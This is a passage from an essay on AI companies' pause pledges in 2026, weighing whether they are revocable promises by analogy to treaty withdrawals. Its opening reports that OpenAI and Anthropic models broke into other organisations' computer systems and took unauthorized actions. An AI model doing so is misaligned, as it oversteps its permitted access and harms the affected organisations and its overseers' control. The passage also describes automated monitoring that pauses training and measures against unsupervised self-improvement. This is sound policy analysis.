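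### Pauses, promises and proposals in late 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in its reinforcement learning. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns.

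These pauses were actions, not promises, so there was nothing to revoke before it took effect. A company that has paused can start again, and by September Anthropic had resumed most of the work. Ending a pause breaks a promise only if the company has said how long it will last or what must happen first. When OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September, it said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Resuming without them would break a promise it was already performing, which is a clearer wrong than withdrawing a promise that has not yet come due.

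On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer list of measures. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas also reports that it had moved more than 100 technical employees to other work, including alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

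By 30 November Anthropic had already let its November start pass, but the rest of the delay, into January, had only been announced. Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had caused it. He seems to have been describing a schedule, which Grotius would call a report of what the speaker now intends. If Anthropic found its safeguards ready before Christmas and began early, it would have changed a plan, and it would be hard to name anyone it had wronged.

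The same announcement contained at least one real pledge. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do research on future models, as part of an effort to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. The promise takes effect again with every new model, so Anthropic could withdraw it between models, but withdrawing it on the tenth day of a waiting period would be a breach.

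OpenAI has partly automated the decision to pause. According to Fortune (2026), its new monitoring tools alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pause the work automatically if the staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. An automatic pause, like the document that Parfit's Russian nobleman signed, takes effect without a new decision that temptation could influence. But a company can reprogram its own tools, whereas the nobleman needed his wife's consent to revoke the document.

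Other statements are too loose to bind anyone much. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's view that it is possible to build AI safely, followed in brackets by "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has the form of a pause pledge, but its trigger is the company's own belief, which nobody else can check.

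Two further commitments, made in September, have no threshold. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month both companies joined several others in signing a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves. Altman's promise answered Amodei's, so if Anthropic withdrew, OpenAI could say that it had admitted evaluators in reliance on Anthropic doing the same. OpenAI could also end their access, but the evaluators would still know what they had already seen.

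Amodei's remaining points were proposals for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for rules "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such proposals do not bind their author until a legislature adopts them. The second proposal closely resembles what Anthropic promised to do by itself in 2023. This is consistent with its reasons for version 3.0, since a law would stop its rivals too. It also means that Anthropic still thinks the old rule is a good one, provided that everybody has to follow it.

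| Pledge | Published | Trigger | How it can change | Who might rely on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop competing and assist a rival | 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | No procedure stated | The rival | OpenAI has not declared the trigger met |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | September 2023 | A model needs safeguards that are not ready | By the board, after consulting the trust | Employees, rivals, legislators, the public | Replaced in February 2026 |
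| Seoul signatories: do not develop or deploy | May 2024 | A company cannot keep risk below its threshold | Companies may change their approach and explain why | Governments, other signatories | Voluntary |
| Anthropic: delay if ahead, or if rivals are safe | February 2026 | Clear evidence about competitors | By the board, after consulting the trust | Mainly rivals | Commitments on competitors remain in the July 2026 version |
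| Anthropic: wait 14 days | November 2026 | Each newly trained model | No procedure reported | The public, other developers | Announced |

The July version in the fourth row of pledges is 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth update in less than five months.

### A notice of withdrawal or an undertaking

Since states can revoke a notice of withdrawal more easily than an undertaking, it matters which of the two a pause pledge resembles.

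There is a fair case for calling a pause pledge a notice, because the developer is announcing that it will leave an activity when some event occurs. Until then it carries on as before, as Britain remained a full member of the European Union after giving notice. If the developer revokes the pledge before the event, nothing changes. Its customers and investors may well be relieved, as the members of the International Criminal Court seem to have been when Hungary decided to stay. On this view, a company that could have stopped training models without asking anyone should not need permission to continue.

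Anthropic's pledge to pause differs from a notice of withdrawal, which ends duties that its maker already has. Anthropic had no duty to build stronger models that the pledge could end, so the pledge could only add a duty to pause. Revoking it also did not restore any earlier agreement with the people the pause would have protected.

The interests at stake support the same conclusion. Hungary's revocation kept in place a court that could protect people, while Anthropic's removed a protection, though an uncertain one. The 2023 pledge also had effect before any test result, since it already required Anthropic to test its models and set its finances in order. In Stair's terms, the condition applied to the performance and not to the obligation. Anthropic was bound from September 2023, and the tests determined whether and when it had to stop.

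A pause pledge is therefore an undertaking, but an unusual one if it has an amendment clause. Anthropic's pledge resembles one of Molina's commitments, because Anthropic could not ignore it while it was in force but could revoke it by following its own procedure. California's SB 53 now puts large developers in much the same position.

A developer with the power to revoke its pledge must still decide when to use it. As a model approaches the threshold, the promise becomes more valuable to everyone else and the developer becomes more eager to drop it. A board member quoted by Semafor defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will beg to be released when he hears the Sirens. A promise to pause despite competition is meant for times of fierce competition, so such competition is a poor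 reason to revoke it. New evidence that the tests do not measure danger would be a much better reason.

A developer could offer more than Anthropic did, and still be free to learn from experience, by promising six months' notice before weakening a pledge. The United States promised the same notice before ending its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. With such a clause, Anthropic's old promise to pause would have lasted until 24 August 2026. That would have given employees time to leave and legislators time to act, but it would have been of limited use to people who had no way of avoiding the danger.

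Anthropic could also give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over weakening a promise to pause, so that the company would no longer be the only judge of its reasons for doing so. The board has to consult the trust before changing the policy, but it does not need the trust's consent. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, so the company is evidently willing to let it decide some things.

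The objection to both ideas is that developers might respond by promising nothing. Habryka's criticism of the old policy is somewhat persuasive here, because a company that binds itself to an unworkable rule may discredit the whole practice of making pledges. A more modest limit would avoid most of this problem. A developer could accept that any change to its pledge applies only to models it has not yet begun to train, just as Rwanda's withdrawal could not affect pending cases. It could then correct a bad rule for future models, but it could not abandon the pledge for a half-trained model after seeing its test results.
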